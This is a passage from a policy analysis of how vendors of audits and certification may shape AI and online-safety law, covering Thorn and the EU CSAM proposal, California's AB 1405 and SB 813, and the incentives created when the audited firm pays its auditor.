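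According to Meyer (2023), in *Thorny questions hit European Commission over proposal for surveillance of uploads*, Thorn replied that its sales of Safer generate no profit and that it relies on donations for the rest of its costs. This answers the charge that somebody is getting rich, but Thorn could still have a financial interest in the law, because sales pay for engineers whom it would otherwise have to fund from donations. A larger market would let it do more of the work it believes in. Arda Gerkens, the former director of a Dutch hotline for reporting abuse, said that groups like Thorn pushed the law both because they thought it right and because they had "a commercial interest in doing so". Her description would also fit the invented Fieldfare.

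The evidence of access is much stronger for Thorn than for Gray Swan. Days before the proposal came out, Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible for it, wrote to Thorn's executive director that Thorn had "helped provide evidence that has served as the basis to draft this proposal". In the same letter, quoted by Meyer, she asked Thorn to help make the launch a success. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had joined a video conference with Thorn's co-founder, the actor Ashton Kutcher, in November 2020. After the launch, the Commission repeatedly helped Thorn gain access to meetings of ministers and national representatives.

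Among critics, however, European Digital Rights, an association of civil liberties groups, complained that Johansson never met with it, and Gerkens said the commissioner had not accepted her invitation to visit the hotline. Thorn told Meyer that it had unique expertise and shared it with policymakers. That may explain why officials wanted to hear from Thorn, but they could have listened to its critics too.

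Thorn's requests are on record in Thorn's *Protecting Children from Sexual Abuse* (2022), a position paper that takes the proposal article by article. It welcomed compulsory detection, and asked for several changes:

- Companies should be free to search voluntarily, without waiting for an order.
- Partner organisations, including those that build detection tools, should be able to request access to the planned EU Centre's databases of known material.
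- The committee advising the Centre on technology should include technical experts independent of online services, along with experts from law enforcement and representatives of civil society.
- The Centre should have its own budget, staff and security system, and not depend on Europol, the EU's police agency, for them.

Thorn's request to allow voluntary searching has a good public-interest argument. Under the proposal, a service that was already looking for abuse images would have had to stop until it received an order, which Thorn thought could take one to two years. Thorn pointed out that when many companies stopped searching in 2021 because of legal uncertainty, reports of abuse material from the EU fell by 58%. Allowing voluntary searching would also have kept Thorn's existing customers while the orders created new ones.

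Access to the databases would help toolmakers, including Thorn, improve their products. Thorn wanted the committee's experts to be independent of the online services, but did not ask that they also be independent of companies selling detection tools, even though the committee would give opinions on those tools. The request to separate the Centre from Europol has no obvious benefit for a seller, and is some evidence that Thorn was thinking about more than sales.

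Thorn published this paper in September 2022, four months after the Commission's proposal, so comparing the two texts cannot show what Thorn asked for while officials were drafting. Earlier documents might, but the Commission refused to release the two that the journalists requested, Thorn's email in answer to Johansson's letter and a one-page policy document. Thorn had argued that disclosure would harm its commercial interest.

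The Commission released a first set of papers only after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, intervened. By the time the journalists published their investigation, she was looking into four more of their complaints. A non-profit can have legitimate trade secrets, and a refusal to release pages does not prove that they contain a draft clause, but without those pages researchers cannot make the most important comparison.

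People also disagree about whether the public would have been worse off. The EU's own legal service warned that the proposal could lead to "permanent surveillance of all interpersonal communications", and Apple concluded that such scanning could not preserve privacy and security. The 58% fall shows that searching finds material that would otherwise go unreported, but those searches were voluntary, so the figure does not show that searches needed to be mandatory.

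Thorn did not get compulsory detection. On 30 October 2025 Denmark, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, announced plans to remove the detection orders from the Council's text and make the voluntary regime permanent. The Internet Watch Foundation, one of Thorn's allies, expressed regret at the plan to drop the detection orders in *IWF welcomes Danish Presidency efforts to prevent legal gap in CSAM detection* (2025).

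According to Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe* (2026), the temporary exemption allowing companies to search voluntarily for abuse material was due to expire on 3 April 2026 because the EU institutions could not agree on its scope. The Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images. The Commission and the Council also wanted to cover new material and grooming, meaning attempts by adults to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. Thorn supported the broader version, arguing that these threats are growing fastest. Detecting them also requires AI rather than a database of known images. Thorn expected a new law to take 12 to 18 months to agree and put into effect, or until well into 2027.

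Thorn had money at stake, had exceptional access and made public requests, yet its customers lost the legal basis they had before the campaign. A list of meetings is therefore a poor way to predict who will win. Thorn may well have influenced the original proposal, as Johansson's letter suggests, but opponents in the Parliament and the member states had influence later.

### Certification bodies and the EU AI Act

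The absence of a provision that vendors would have wanted can also be useful evidence. TIC Council represents companies that test, inspect and certify products around the world, and the TÜV association represents Germany's technical inspection companies. Their members would gain if the EU AI Act required outside assessment of every high-risk system.

The Act does not do this. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit, providers assess their own systems. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor if the provider has not fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing checks, which often involve an outside body.

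The Commission's first draft in 2021 had much the same division, so any campaign to extend outside assessment to hiring or credit systems failed. Lobbying might still have protected the outside checks that remain. An investigator would have to compare the associations' papers with successive drafts to find out. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, which would also delay any new income for the assessors. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they control the law.

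### Schellman, A-LIGN and the White House accord

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity, and a note at the head of her article discloses that the firm sells the services she discusses.

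Desai's criticism is fair, because a company could keep its promise by hiring an assessor who had helped design the safety controls under review. She also warned that customers might mistake a favourable report on a narrow set of tests for an endorsement of the whole system.

Her proposals differ in how much they could keep other sellers out. Much depends on how a government or the companies would draft them.

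| Request | How the public could gain | Whom it could exclude | A more open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose commercial ties | Readers can spot a conflict | Hardly anyone | None needed |
| State a report's scope and limits | Readers know what the assessor left out | Hardly anyone | None needed |
| Minimum qualifications | Incompetent assessors cannot sell reports | Skilled model testers, if the rule demands an accounting licence | A practical test that anyone may take |
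| Independent quality review | Reviewers catch poor work | Small firms, if the review has a high fixed cost | A fee that depends on revenue |
| Accreditation "where appropriate" | An outside body checks competence and impartiality | New firms waiting for a decision | Provisional approval with closer supervision |

Desai did not ask for the most exclusionary versions. She wrote that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both have necessary skills, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. She also wanted the process to be practical for smaller developers, which would spare them a burden and give assessors customers beyond the six companies that signed the accord.

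Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another assessor, was unusually open about how his own trade benefits. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), published three days after Desai's article, he argued that a credible market protects the public and also "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut".

Suppose a thorough audit costs a careful auditor $2 million, and two rivals charge less. One reads the developer's policies for a week and charges $200,000. The other does the thorough audit with better software and charges $1.7 million. The public needs protection from the first rival but would benefit from the second. A rule that sets minimum tests and the access an auditor must have would exclude only the first. Requiring ten years in the business could exclude both, if both are new.

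The two articles are modest evidence of influence. Schellman and A-LIGN have a financial interest and made public requests, but publishing an article doesn't show that they had access to the people who negotiated the accord. There is also no sign so far that the accord's text matches their requests. Stan lists five dated commitments that the companies made in December, and none concerns an auditor's qualifications. The companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, a month before the deadline for their minimum standards for technical safety controls. An auditor could therefore start work before the company has decided what its controls should achieve, and an accreditation rule would not help with that.

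### The AICPA and AIUC certificate

While Desai and Sullivan were asking for rules, part of the accounting profession was already preparing a product that those rules might favour. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer a certification. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy). According to the Journal of Accountancy, the certification is a pilot, and a full launch is expected in early 2027.

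The certification combines two existing checks, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accounting firm reports on a company's controls over its information systems, using criteria that the AICPA maintains. AIUC-1 is AIUC's own standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. Desai says the combined offer includes technical tests of the agents every quarter. These tests improve on a review of documents, and a quarterly schedule makes sense for products that change often, but it also brings in income four times a year.

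Several organisations have a stake in the certificate. AIUC wrote one of the two standards, accredits the auditors who apply it and sells insurance for AI agents. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, the accounting firm EisnerAmper said its partners had helped to develop the certification. Schellman is also linked to AIUC, and a notice describing both firms lists the AIUC-1 website and Schellman as contacts for more information. Desai called the joint offer "a promising step" in an article whose opening note discloses Schellman's business only in general terms and does not mention AIUC.

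If AIUC, as an insurer, has to pay when a certified agent causes a loss, it has more reason than an ordinary certifier to want tests that find real faults. But this incentive applies only to losses the policy covers. A business that buys an agent might insure itself against leaked customer data, but the policy would not necessarily pay a hospital whose records a criminal stole with the help of the same model.

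The AICPA has been open about wanting to help set requirements. In a report with its Canadian counterpart, it called it key that accountants become active in developing criteria and assurance requirements for AI, partly because of the profession's long experience with assurance standards, according to a summary by the New York State Society of CPAs (NYSSCPA, 2025). This is a statement of ambition more than a request for a particular clause, and the certificate itself is voluntary.

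This would change if a law named the certificate as the way to comply. Only licensed accounting firms may issue a SOC 2 report, so an evaluator such as METR could not complete the assessment itself, even if it were better at finding dangerous behaviour. The legislature could avoid this by specifying the tests and independence it wants and accepting any assessor who can meet those requirements. It would also have to ask whether a review of business risk covers the danger it is concerned about.

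## Reading a bill for clauses that favour sellers

A law can favour a certificate's issuers without naming the certificate. California's AB 1405 lets licensed accountants meet several of the law's duties by following the AICPA's code of conduct and its attestation standards, which govern how accountants report on other people's claims. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, along with SB 813, a companion law on independent verification organisations (IVOs).

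Neither law makes an AI developer buy an audit. *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several earlier California bills that included compulsory audits at some stage, but none had put an audit requirement into law. California has therefore decided who may sell audits before requiring anyone to buy them, which makes it easier to examine the rules for sellers separately from the case for audits.

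The best method is to compare a bill's drafts. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the bill's versions with additions and deletions marked. Senators replaced most of a July 2025 draft on 25 August 2026, twelve days after the last committee vote, and both houses passed the result on 30 August. Late rewrites are common at the end of a session, but they are a good place to start reading because they give critics little time to respond.

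### Who may sell an audit

From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the Government Operations Agency. An applicant must provide its name and contact details, the state laws it audits under, any certificates it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a written procedure. The law requires no exam, degree or minimum experience, so the barrier to entry is low for now.

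The fee could put small auditors at a disadvantage. Under AB 1405, the agency may charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and it estimated that an earlier draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover $5 million and 100 auditors shared the cost equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. That would be a significant expense for a firm of three people but not for a large accounting firm. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost from general taxation, and the agency could try to charge small firms less, but the bill does not require either step.

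The agency may also adopt further standards of independence, competence and conduct. If it later required ten years' experience, for example, the register would become something close to a licence without another vote in the legislature.

The definition of a covered audit changed too. The July 2025 draft covered audits that a state law required. The final version covers any audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, including audits it buys voluntarily. This brings in more sellers and moves the definition towards internal controls, which accountants examine professionally.

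At Larkspur, an auditor who compares the access logs with the list of forty names is examining a control. A team that asks the model 500 dangerous questions is examining the model, and may not need to register. Anthropic, which supported both bills, made a similar distinction in a letter on SB 813, saying that audits assess internal controls while IVOs test the models. The definition may therefore spare evaluators like METR some paperwork. But if a later law required developers to buy a "covered AI audit" and used the same definition, Larkspur might comply without anyone testing its model.

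### A separate route for accountants

Accountants have to register like everyone else, but AB 1405 then treats them differently in three ways, all introduced in the August 2026 rewrite.

An ordinary auditor's report must cover a list of matters, including the evidence for its results, ways to fix each deficiency and any gaps in the auditor's access. A licensed accountant satisfies the list by addressing the required subject and following the profession's own rules: the state's accountancy law and the AICPA's code and attestation standards. Those standards have their own reporting requirements, so an accountant's report may contain much of the same information, but the AICPA decides what goes in it rather than the legislature.

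The same three sets of rules also substitute for AB 1405's duties on independence, objectivity and integrity. One of those duties is to obey any further standards of conduct that the agency adopts, so the exemption, read literally, covers those standards too. If the agency later found that auditors were too close to their clients and tightened its standards, the new rule would bind Fieldfare but might not bind an accounting firm doing the same work. The law also doesn't specify an edition of the AICPA's code, so the AICPA could presumably change what California requires by revising the code.

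Complaints also follow separate routes. The agency may investigate an ordinary auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures and reports back. The text does not make clear how the agency would reach that determination, or whether it could remove the accountant from the register while the board was investigating.

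Specialists may still register and compete, but accountants can comply more cheaply and predictably because they can keep one rulebook for AI audits and the rest of their assurance work.

### What else changed in the rewrite

| Subject | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the client | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only during the audit, along with seeking or negotiating a job |
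| Auditing a former employer | Banned for 12 months | Banned for 12 months for individuals who had a material role in the subject of the audit |
| Financial ties | No financial interest in the client apart from the audit fee | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Auditing one's own work | No rule | Banned |
| Describing methods | Enough detail for outsiders to judge them, with documents to support any claims | References to standards and a description of the basis for any claims; auditors may redact trade secrets |
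| Gaps in the audit | No specific rule | The report must describe them |
| False statements | Explicit ban on knowing, material misrepresentation in a report | No such ban; the auditor signs a statement that the audit followed the law |
| Enforcement | The agency collects complaints and shares them with other agencies | The agency may investigate, remove auditors and refer cases to the Attorney General |

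The change to the cooling-off period benefits both auditors and developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, explains that the 12-month ban was meant to prevent collusion. Under the final law, an auditor could sign Larkspur's report on Friday and ask Larkspur for a job on Monday. If she already plans to ask, she may soften the report without negotiating anything. A year's delay would weaken that incentive.

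A legislator could have had good reasons to shorten the ban without hearing from any vendor, although the public still loses some protection. California law voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job, and the earlier drafts had to override that law expressly. A long ban could also worsen the shortage of auditors, since some people would avoid the work if it barred them from joining their best prospective employers for a year.

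The change to the rule on methods makes auditors harder to check. Suppose Fieldfare claims that its tests catch nine in ten attempts to misuse a model. Under the July 2025 draft, it would have had to file documents supporting the claim and describe its procedure in enough detail for a third party to assess, and the agency would have published both. Under the final law, Fieldfare can cite the standards it applies, describe the basis for the claim in general terms and redact its trade secrets, so a university researcher who doubted the figure might be unable to check it.

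Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them. The legislature could have let auditors file the sensitive details confidentially with the agency. An established trade can also cite a standard more easily than a new one can. AB 1405 mentions standards from professional accountancy bodies and international standard-setters, but there may not yet be a standard for the best method of finding dangerous behaviour in a new model.

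Other changes went against sellers' interests. A firm may no longer audit a control that it designed or operated for the client, which restricts a profitable combination of consulting and auditing. It must also disclose what it could not examine. The final law adds a procedure, missing from earlier drafts, for removing a bad auditor from the register. Listing only the weakened clauses would therefore misrepresent the rewrite. However, the accountants' separate route covers both the ban on auditing one's own work and the duty to disclose gaps, so for accountants the strength of these two requirements depends on the profession's own rules.

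### What survived in SB 813

SB 813 changed much more than AB 1405 on its way to becoming law, and accountants lost some of what they had gained. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the bill's drafts back to March 2025, when it would have let private bodies approved by the Attorney General certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless it had intentionally done wrong. In May 2025, legislators reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut. The January 2026 draft dropped the presumption.

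A much weaker clause appeared in July 2026 and became law. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

Suppose Larkspur expects to lose $20 million to lawsuits like the hospital's. A defence that cut the expected loss by 90% would be worth $18 million, so Larkspur would pay $2 million for the audit that secured it. If a clean audit is only one piece of evidence and cuts the expected loss by 5%, it is worth $1 million. Larkspur would not pay $2 million for that audit, but it would pay $200,000 for a review of documents if the court gave both the same weight. The clause's effect on sellers therefore depends on how demanding the identified standards are. Courts might have admitted such audits without the clause, in which case its effect is smaller than in this example.

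The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that the clause could make companies feel they have to buy voluntary audits. *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary, and the law states that no company has to hire an IVO. Both descriptions can be right, because a developer's lawyers may recommend an audit that no law requires.

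The standards commission in the July draft was later dropped. In June, the bill gave one of the commission's seven seats to the president of the California Board of Accountancy, which regulates accountants, or a delegate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that McNerney agreed to give the seat instead to a working accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession". Specialist AI auditors had no seat of their own.

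On 24 August, legislators removed the whole commission and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. They had reasons unrelated to accountants. Assembly staff expected the commission version to cost the state tens of millions of dollars, and the California Chamber of Commerce had argued that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI. Two days later, legislators removed accountants from the list of groups the agency should consult. The list still includes AI auditors, so the agency should still consult accountants who audit AI.

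The amendments of 26 August also favoured sellers. The previous draft required an IVO to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The final version drops "financial" and lets the company pay its assessor at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

SB 813 leaves the most valuable decisions to the agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO. It must first consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they work for companies that IVOs will assess. Vendors and developers who did not get what they wanted from the legislature can lobby the agency instead, where fewer people will be watching.

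### Comparing the requests with the text

CalCPA, the professional society for California's accountants, published a position paper, *Building Trust in Emerging Systems*, in early 2026. The paper names neither bill, but in it CalCPA asks policymakers to base AI rules on the profession's "proven assurance framework", which it calls plug-and-play. It also asks them not to weaken confidence by admitting providers that lack comparable standards and oversight.

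AB 1405 grants the first request almost exactly, by letting accountants use their existing rules, which the law lists by name. It does not grant the second request, because anyone may register, but the new duties on specialists bring them closer to the comparable standards CalCPA wanted.

On the ladder of evidence, this puts CalCPA at the level of a stated request followed by matching text. The clauses are so unusual that someone who knew accountancy law probably helped write them, but that could have been the Board of Accountancy, the public body that licenses accountants. The board had opposed an earlier draft, warning of inconsistent audits and "overlapping regulatory responsibilities". Sending complaints about accountants to the board addresses the board's objection at least as well as it addresses CalCPA's.

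The technology industry had asked for something similar. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed AB 1405 in a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They called the market for AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They stressed that auditors should be appropriately certified professionals who are bound by standards and face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct.

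The letter is consistent with three motives for the likely buyers of audits to ask for credentials that would raise the price. They may have wanted competent auditors. They may have preferred accounting firms, with which large companies have long relationships, to unfamiliar evaluators who specialise in attacking models. Or they may have wanted delay, since a demand for fully credentialed auditors is hard to meet when nobody has agreed on the credential.

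The Business Software Alliance (2025) objected that auditors lacked comprehensive standards and a robust framework for professional conduct, and that these might not exist by 2027, when the draft would have taken effect. The final law starts in 2029. The alliance preferred impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves, and it still opposed SB 813 after the final amendments. Its members include OpenAI, which would buy audits, and EY, which already sells assurance, so its letter is not reliable evidence of what either company wanted.

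The industry did not get everything it wanted. In its joint letter, it asked for auditors to have a duty of confidentiality, but the rewrite dropped a section that strictly limited what auditors could disclose about their clients. Accountants have their own confidentiality rules, so developers may again find it safer to hire an accountant.

Specialist vendors have a different record. Werner (2025), in *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*, reports that Shea Brown, founder of the auditing firm BABL AI, testified for AB 1405 in spring 2025. He also represented the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, of which he is a founding member. BABL AI had an interest in official recognition for its trade, but the draft it supported included the 12-month ban on jobs with clients and the duty to describe methods in detail. Its public support for these rules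 makes it an unlikely source of the later amendments that relaxed them, although it might have welcomed those changes privately.

There is less evidence on Eticas, another firm that audits algorithms. It is listed among SB 813's supporters in July 2026, which shows its position but not whether it asked for anything in particular. A-LIGN joined AB 1405's supporters between 15 and 25 August, around the time of the rewrite. It may have liked the new text, or it may equally have written in because the bill had started moving again after a year in committee.

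Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored SB 813. In California, a bill's sponsor promotes it from outside the legislature and usually helps draft it. Fathom argued that IVOs would adapt faster than regulators, put experts in charge of standards, give careful developers a market advantage and create "a de facto national standard". California adopted the IVO, so Fathom almost certainly influenced the central idea. Legislative analyses name a bill's sponsor but not the sponsor's donors, so to judge whether Fathom is also a vendor, a reader would need to find out whether Fathom, its staff or its funders expect to own, run or invest in an IVO.

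Statements of support can also become outdated when a bill is amended. Deb (2026), writing for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic and investment organisation, endorsed the two bills in June as a "two-tiered, voluntary framework", but legislators deleted the two tiers in August. Legislative staff were still quoting letters from Fathom and the Chamber of Commerce about earlier versions as the final votes approached. CalMatters' undated list of opponents includes Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people. Their opposition makes much more sense if it concerned the original defence against lawsuits than if it concerned the final law.

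The match shows that AB 1405 gave organised accountants something they wanted, very late and in language close to their own. It cannot show whether CalCPA's paper caused the change, because the accountancy board and the developers' trade groups had made compatible requests. It also cannot show that the public is worse off, which would require evidence that accountants working under their own code find fewer dangers, or charge more for finding them, than they would under the rules that apply to everyone else.

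### What research on licensing adds

Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, surveyed American workers and found that having a licence legally required for a job was associated with about 18% higher pay. Government certification, which recognises qualified people but lets others do the same work, had a much smaller effect. Some of the 18% may reflect differences in skill that the survey did not capture.

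*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compares occupations that some states license and others do not. It estimates that licensing raises wages and reduces employment. Customers were willing to pay more for a licensed worker, which offset about 80% of the increase in price, but the total benefit to workers and customers still fell by about 12% on average.

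The evidence on whether licensing improves quality is mixed. In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, Barrios (2022) studied a rule that raised the education American accountants need for a licence to 150 credit hours, adding roughly a fifth year of college. Fewer people entered the profession, and Barrios found little sign that those who did were better accountants. But in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that early-twentieth-century laws licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers.

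Licensing can save lives, as it did with midwives, when many practitioners lack basic training and their mistakes are fatal. It seems to help less when it adds a year of general study to an already demanding course. An AI auditor who misses a dangerous capability may do great harm, so it could be worth requiring a test of whether auditors can find such capabilities, which an accounting licence does not test.

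AB 1405's register is much weaker than the licences in these studies, so its effect on fees should be small at first. The research is more relevant to what the agency might add later, especially if a compulsory audit gives existing auditors a larger market to protect.

### The accountants' defence

CalCPA's case is stronger than its self-interest might suggest. Accountants already have licensing, ethics rules, quality controls and a public board that can discipline them, while California's AI agency has to build a comparable system from nothing by 2029. Until then, relying on the accountants' system is better than having none, and applying two sets of rules to the same accountant would add cost without necessarily improving safety.

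Accountants also have a stronger reason to avoid deliberate dishonesty, because losing their licence may end their career. A specialist whom the agency strikes off the AI register can still sell consulting, training or tests that fall outside the definition of a covered audit.

The defence is weaker in cases of incompetence. Suppose an accounting firm reviews Larkspur's controls carefully, follows every attestation standard and never notices that the model helps people make weapons. The board would have to decide whether the firm lacked the skill for the job, which would break the profession's rules on competence, or had met its standards. Deciding that takes people who understand AI testing, and a board set up to discipline accountants may have few. The history of financial audit also gives reason for caution about how well the profession's discipline has worked in its own field.

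The legislature could also have compromised by letting the accountancy board handle complaints about accountants while requiring every auditor's report to cover the same matters and every auditor to follow the agency's later standards. That would have used the existing disciplinary system, the best part of CalCPA's argument, without letting one group of sellers write its own version of the duties.

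### Clauses to look for

- **Entry:** Who may sell, what does registration cost, and can an agency add requirements later?
- **Deemed compliance:** Can one profession satisfy the law by following its own code, and does that code replace future public rules as well?
- **Discipline:** Do all sellers answer to the same body for the same failure?
- **Definition of an audit:** Does someone have to test the AI system, or only the company's controls?
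- **Cooling-off:** How soon may an auditor take a job with the client?
- **Methods:** Can an outsider check how the auditor works, or only which standards it cites?
- **Legal effect:** What does a clean audit do for the developer in court, and would a cheap audit do the same?
- **Reserved seats:** Which sellers help to write the standards, and do their competitors have an equal voice?

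## Checking who chooses and pays the auditor

SB 813 bars an assessor's pay from depending on the result, but a developer can still reward a favourable report by hiring the same assessor again the next year. In most audit markets, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement known as "auditee pays". A short calculation helps show when this arrangement is likely to corrupt the audit and which changes would reduce that risk.

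### When honesty pays

Suppose Larkspur's auditor discovers that the model gives useful help with biological weapons. The auditor can report this or sign a clean report.

If the auditor reports the fault, there is a 60% chance (q) that Larkspur will switch to another auditor. The original auditor would then lose $5 million of profit (F) from future work for Larkspur. The expected cost of reporting the fault is therefore qF, or 0.6 × $5 million = $3 million.

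If the auditor signs a clean report, there is a 5% chance (p) that someone will expose the lie. Exposure would cost the auditor $40 million (L) in fines, lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of lying is pL, or 0.05 × $40 million = $2 million.

The auditor does better by being honest when the expected cost of lying (pL) is greater than the expected cost of an honest report (qF). Here, it gains $1 million on average by lying. Doubling the chance of exposure to 10% would raise the expected cost of lying to $4 million and reverse the result. Having a public body assign auditors would also reverse it, because if Larkspur could not dismiss its auditor, q might fall to 0.1, and the expected cost of an honest report would fall to $500,000.

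The risk q should include only the increase that comes from reporting the fault, since some clients leave anyway. F should include everything else the auditor hopes to sell to Larkspur, such as consulting.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of finding the fault. An auditor that expects to find a fault can save money by not looking. If proper tests cost $2 million, testing and reporting honestly would cost even an assigned auditor $2.5 million, while signing without testing would cost it $2 million. Assigning auditors may therefore fail unless someone also checks their work.

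Many auditors would report the fault whatever it cost them. The formula measures the financial pressure on them, which matters most for firms willing to give in to it.

### What changes when the law requires the audit

In a voluntary market, much of L is lost sales, but under a mandate even a discredited auditor can keep selling audits. If the auditor's $40 million loss includes $20 million in sales that the mandate would protect, pL falls from $2 million to $1 million.

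The law professor Frank Partnoy uses the term "regulatory licence" for the value a certificate has because a rule requires it, regardless of the information it carries. His main example is credit-rating agencies, which grade the risk that borrowers will not repay investors.

In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of officially recognised credit rating agencies, which Congress, local governments and other regulators then adopted. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) report in *The Credit Ratings Game* that seven agencies were recognised at first, mergers reduced them to three, and the SEC admitted no new ones until 2003. Where rules allowed fund managers to buy only well-rated investments, the companies issuing those investments needed a good rating even if investors learned nothing from it.

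Issuers chose and paid the credit rating agencies. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006 as the agencies rated more securities built from mortgages and other loans. In April 2007 an analyst at one agency wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Many securities with the highest rating collapsed over the next two years.

The regulatory licence cannot explain all of this, since the agencies had held it for three decades. They also made honest mistakes. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress that its data and assumptions had led it to badly underestimate the losses. One reason for the timing, according to Bolton and his co-authors, is that fewer borrowers default in a boom, so a bad rating is less likely to come to light. In the formula, p falls when agencies have the most business to gain.

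A mandate can also make auditors more careful. If a regulator can strike an auditor off the approved list, an auditor caught being careless could lose every client at once, which raises L. This works only if auditors expect the regulator to use that power, and a regulator may hesitate when only five firms are approved.

### Whether competition makes auditors honest

Open competition would reduce the rent that a closed list creates, but it would also give Larkspur more chances to find a lenient auditor. Economists disagree about which effect matters more, largely because they make different assumptions about certifiers and buyers.

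In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) gives a reason to want competition among certifiers. He models certifiers that learn a seller's true quality and choose how much of it to reveal, but do not take bribes. Under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, yet it still captures a large share of the gains from trade. Competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they learn.

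A certifier can profit from a stamp that gives buyers no information. Suppose product values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and one certifier stamps every product whose seller pays. If buyers assume that an unstamped product is worthless and that every seller buys the stamp, they will pay the average value, $50, for a stamped product. Even the seller of a worthless product will then pay almost $50 for the stamp. The certifier therefore takes nearly all the money buyers spend, although they learn nothing about a product's value from its stamp.

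In this example, sellers cannot change the quality of what they sell. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that when sellers can change it, they have no reason to invest in quality unless certificates reveal something. Larkspur can make its model safer, so a certificate that shows only that the model passed gives Larkspur little reason to do more than the minimum.

Bribery strengthens the case for a single certifier. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that can offer a seller the top grade in return for a bribe. Buyers always discover a false grade after using the product, and then never trust that certifier again. In the honesty condition, p is therefore 1 and L is all the certifier's future profit.

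To illustrate his formula, suppose quality is again worth between $0 and $100, and an honest certificate sells for $25 and costs nothing to produce. In his model, half the sellers will buy one, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per period. It could instead take a bribe of about $75, but hiding the payment wastes half of it, leaving $37.50. If the certifier values a dollar in the next period at 80 cents today, its future profits are worth $50, so it refuses the bribe. If two certifiers split the market equally at the same price, each has only $25 in future profits to lose, so both would take the bribe.

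Strausz concludes that honest certification favours a single certifier and high prices, sometimes higher than an ordinary monopolist would choose. Approved auditors could defend a closed list on this basis, arguing that their high profits give them something to lose. The argument is much weaker for AI because it depends on buyers always detecting a lie. If Larkspur's auditor has only a 5% chance of being exposed, a high fee gives it more to lose both if it is caught and if it displeases Larkspur.

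Bolton and his co-authors examine a different problem, which they call ratings shopping. In their model, an agency's assessment can be wrong, and the issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it and publish it. Some investors take published ratings at face value. An agency suffers a loss if an investment it rated highly defaults. Two agencies could give investors more information than one, but they also give the issuer a second chance at a good rating. Under a wide range of assumptions, the market is less efficient with two agencies than with one.

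Shopping for auditors can mislead people even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing an audit by luck. If Larkspur commissions five independent audits of the model and publishes only the best, the chance that it can publish a clean report is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies that issuers would pay them up front, whatever the rating. In a model by Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide bad ones. The researchers would therefore also require disclosure of every rating an issuer commissions. They warn that an agency paid in advance may do less careful work, so someone may have to supervise its methods.

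### Lenient vehicle inspections

Vehicle inspections provide evidence on how competition works. In New York, private garages test cars' emissions at prices the state sets. The garages also sell repairs, which are worth far more than the test fee, so they have a reason to keep drivers happy.

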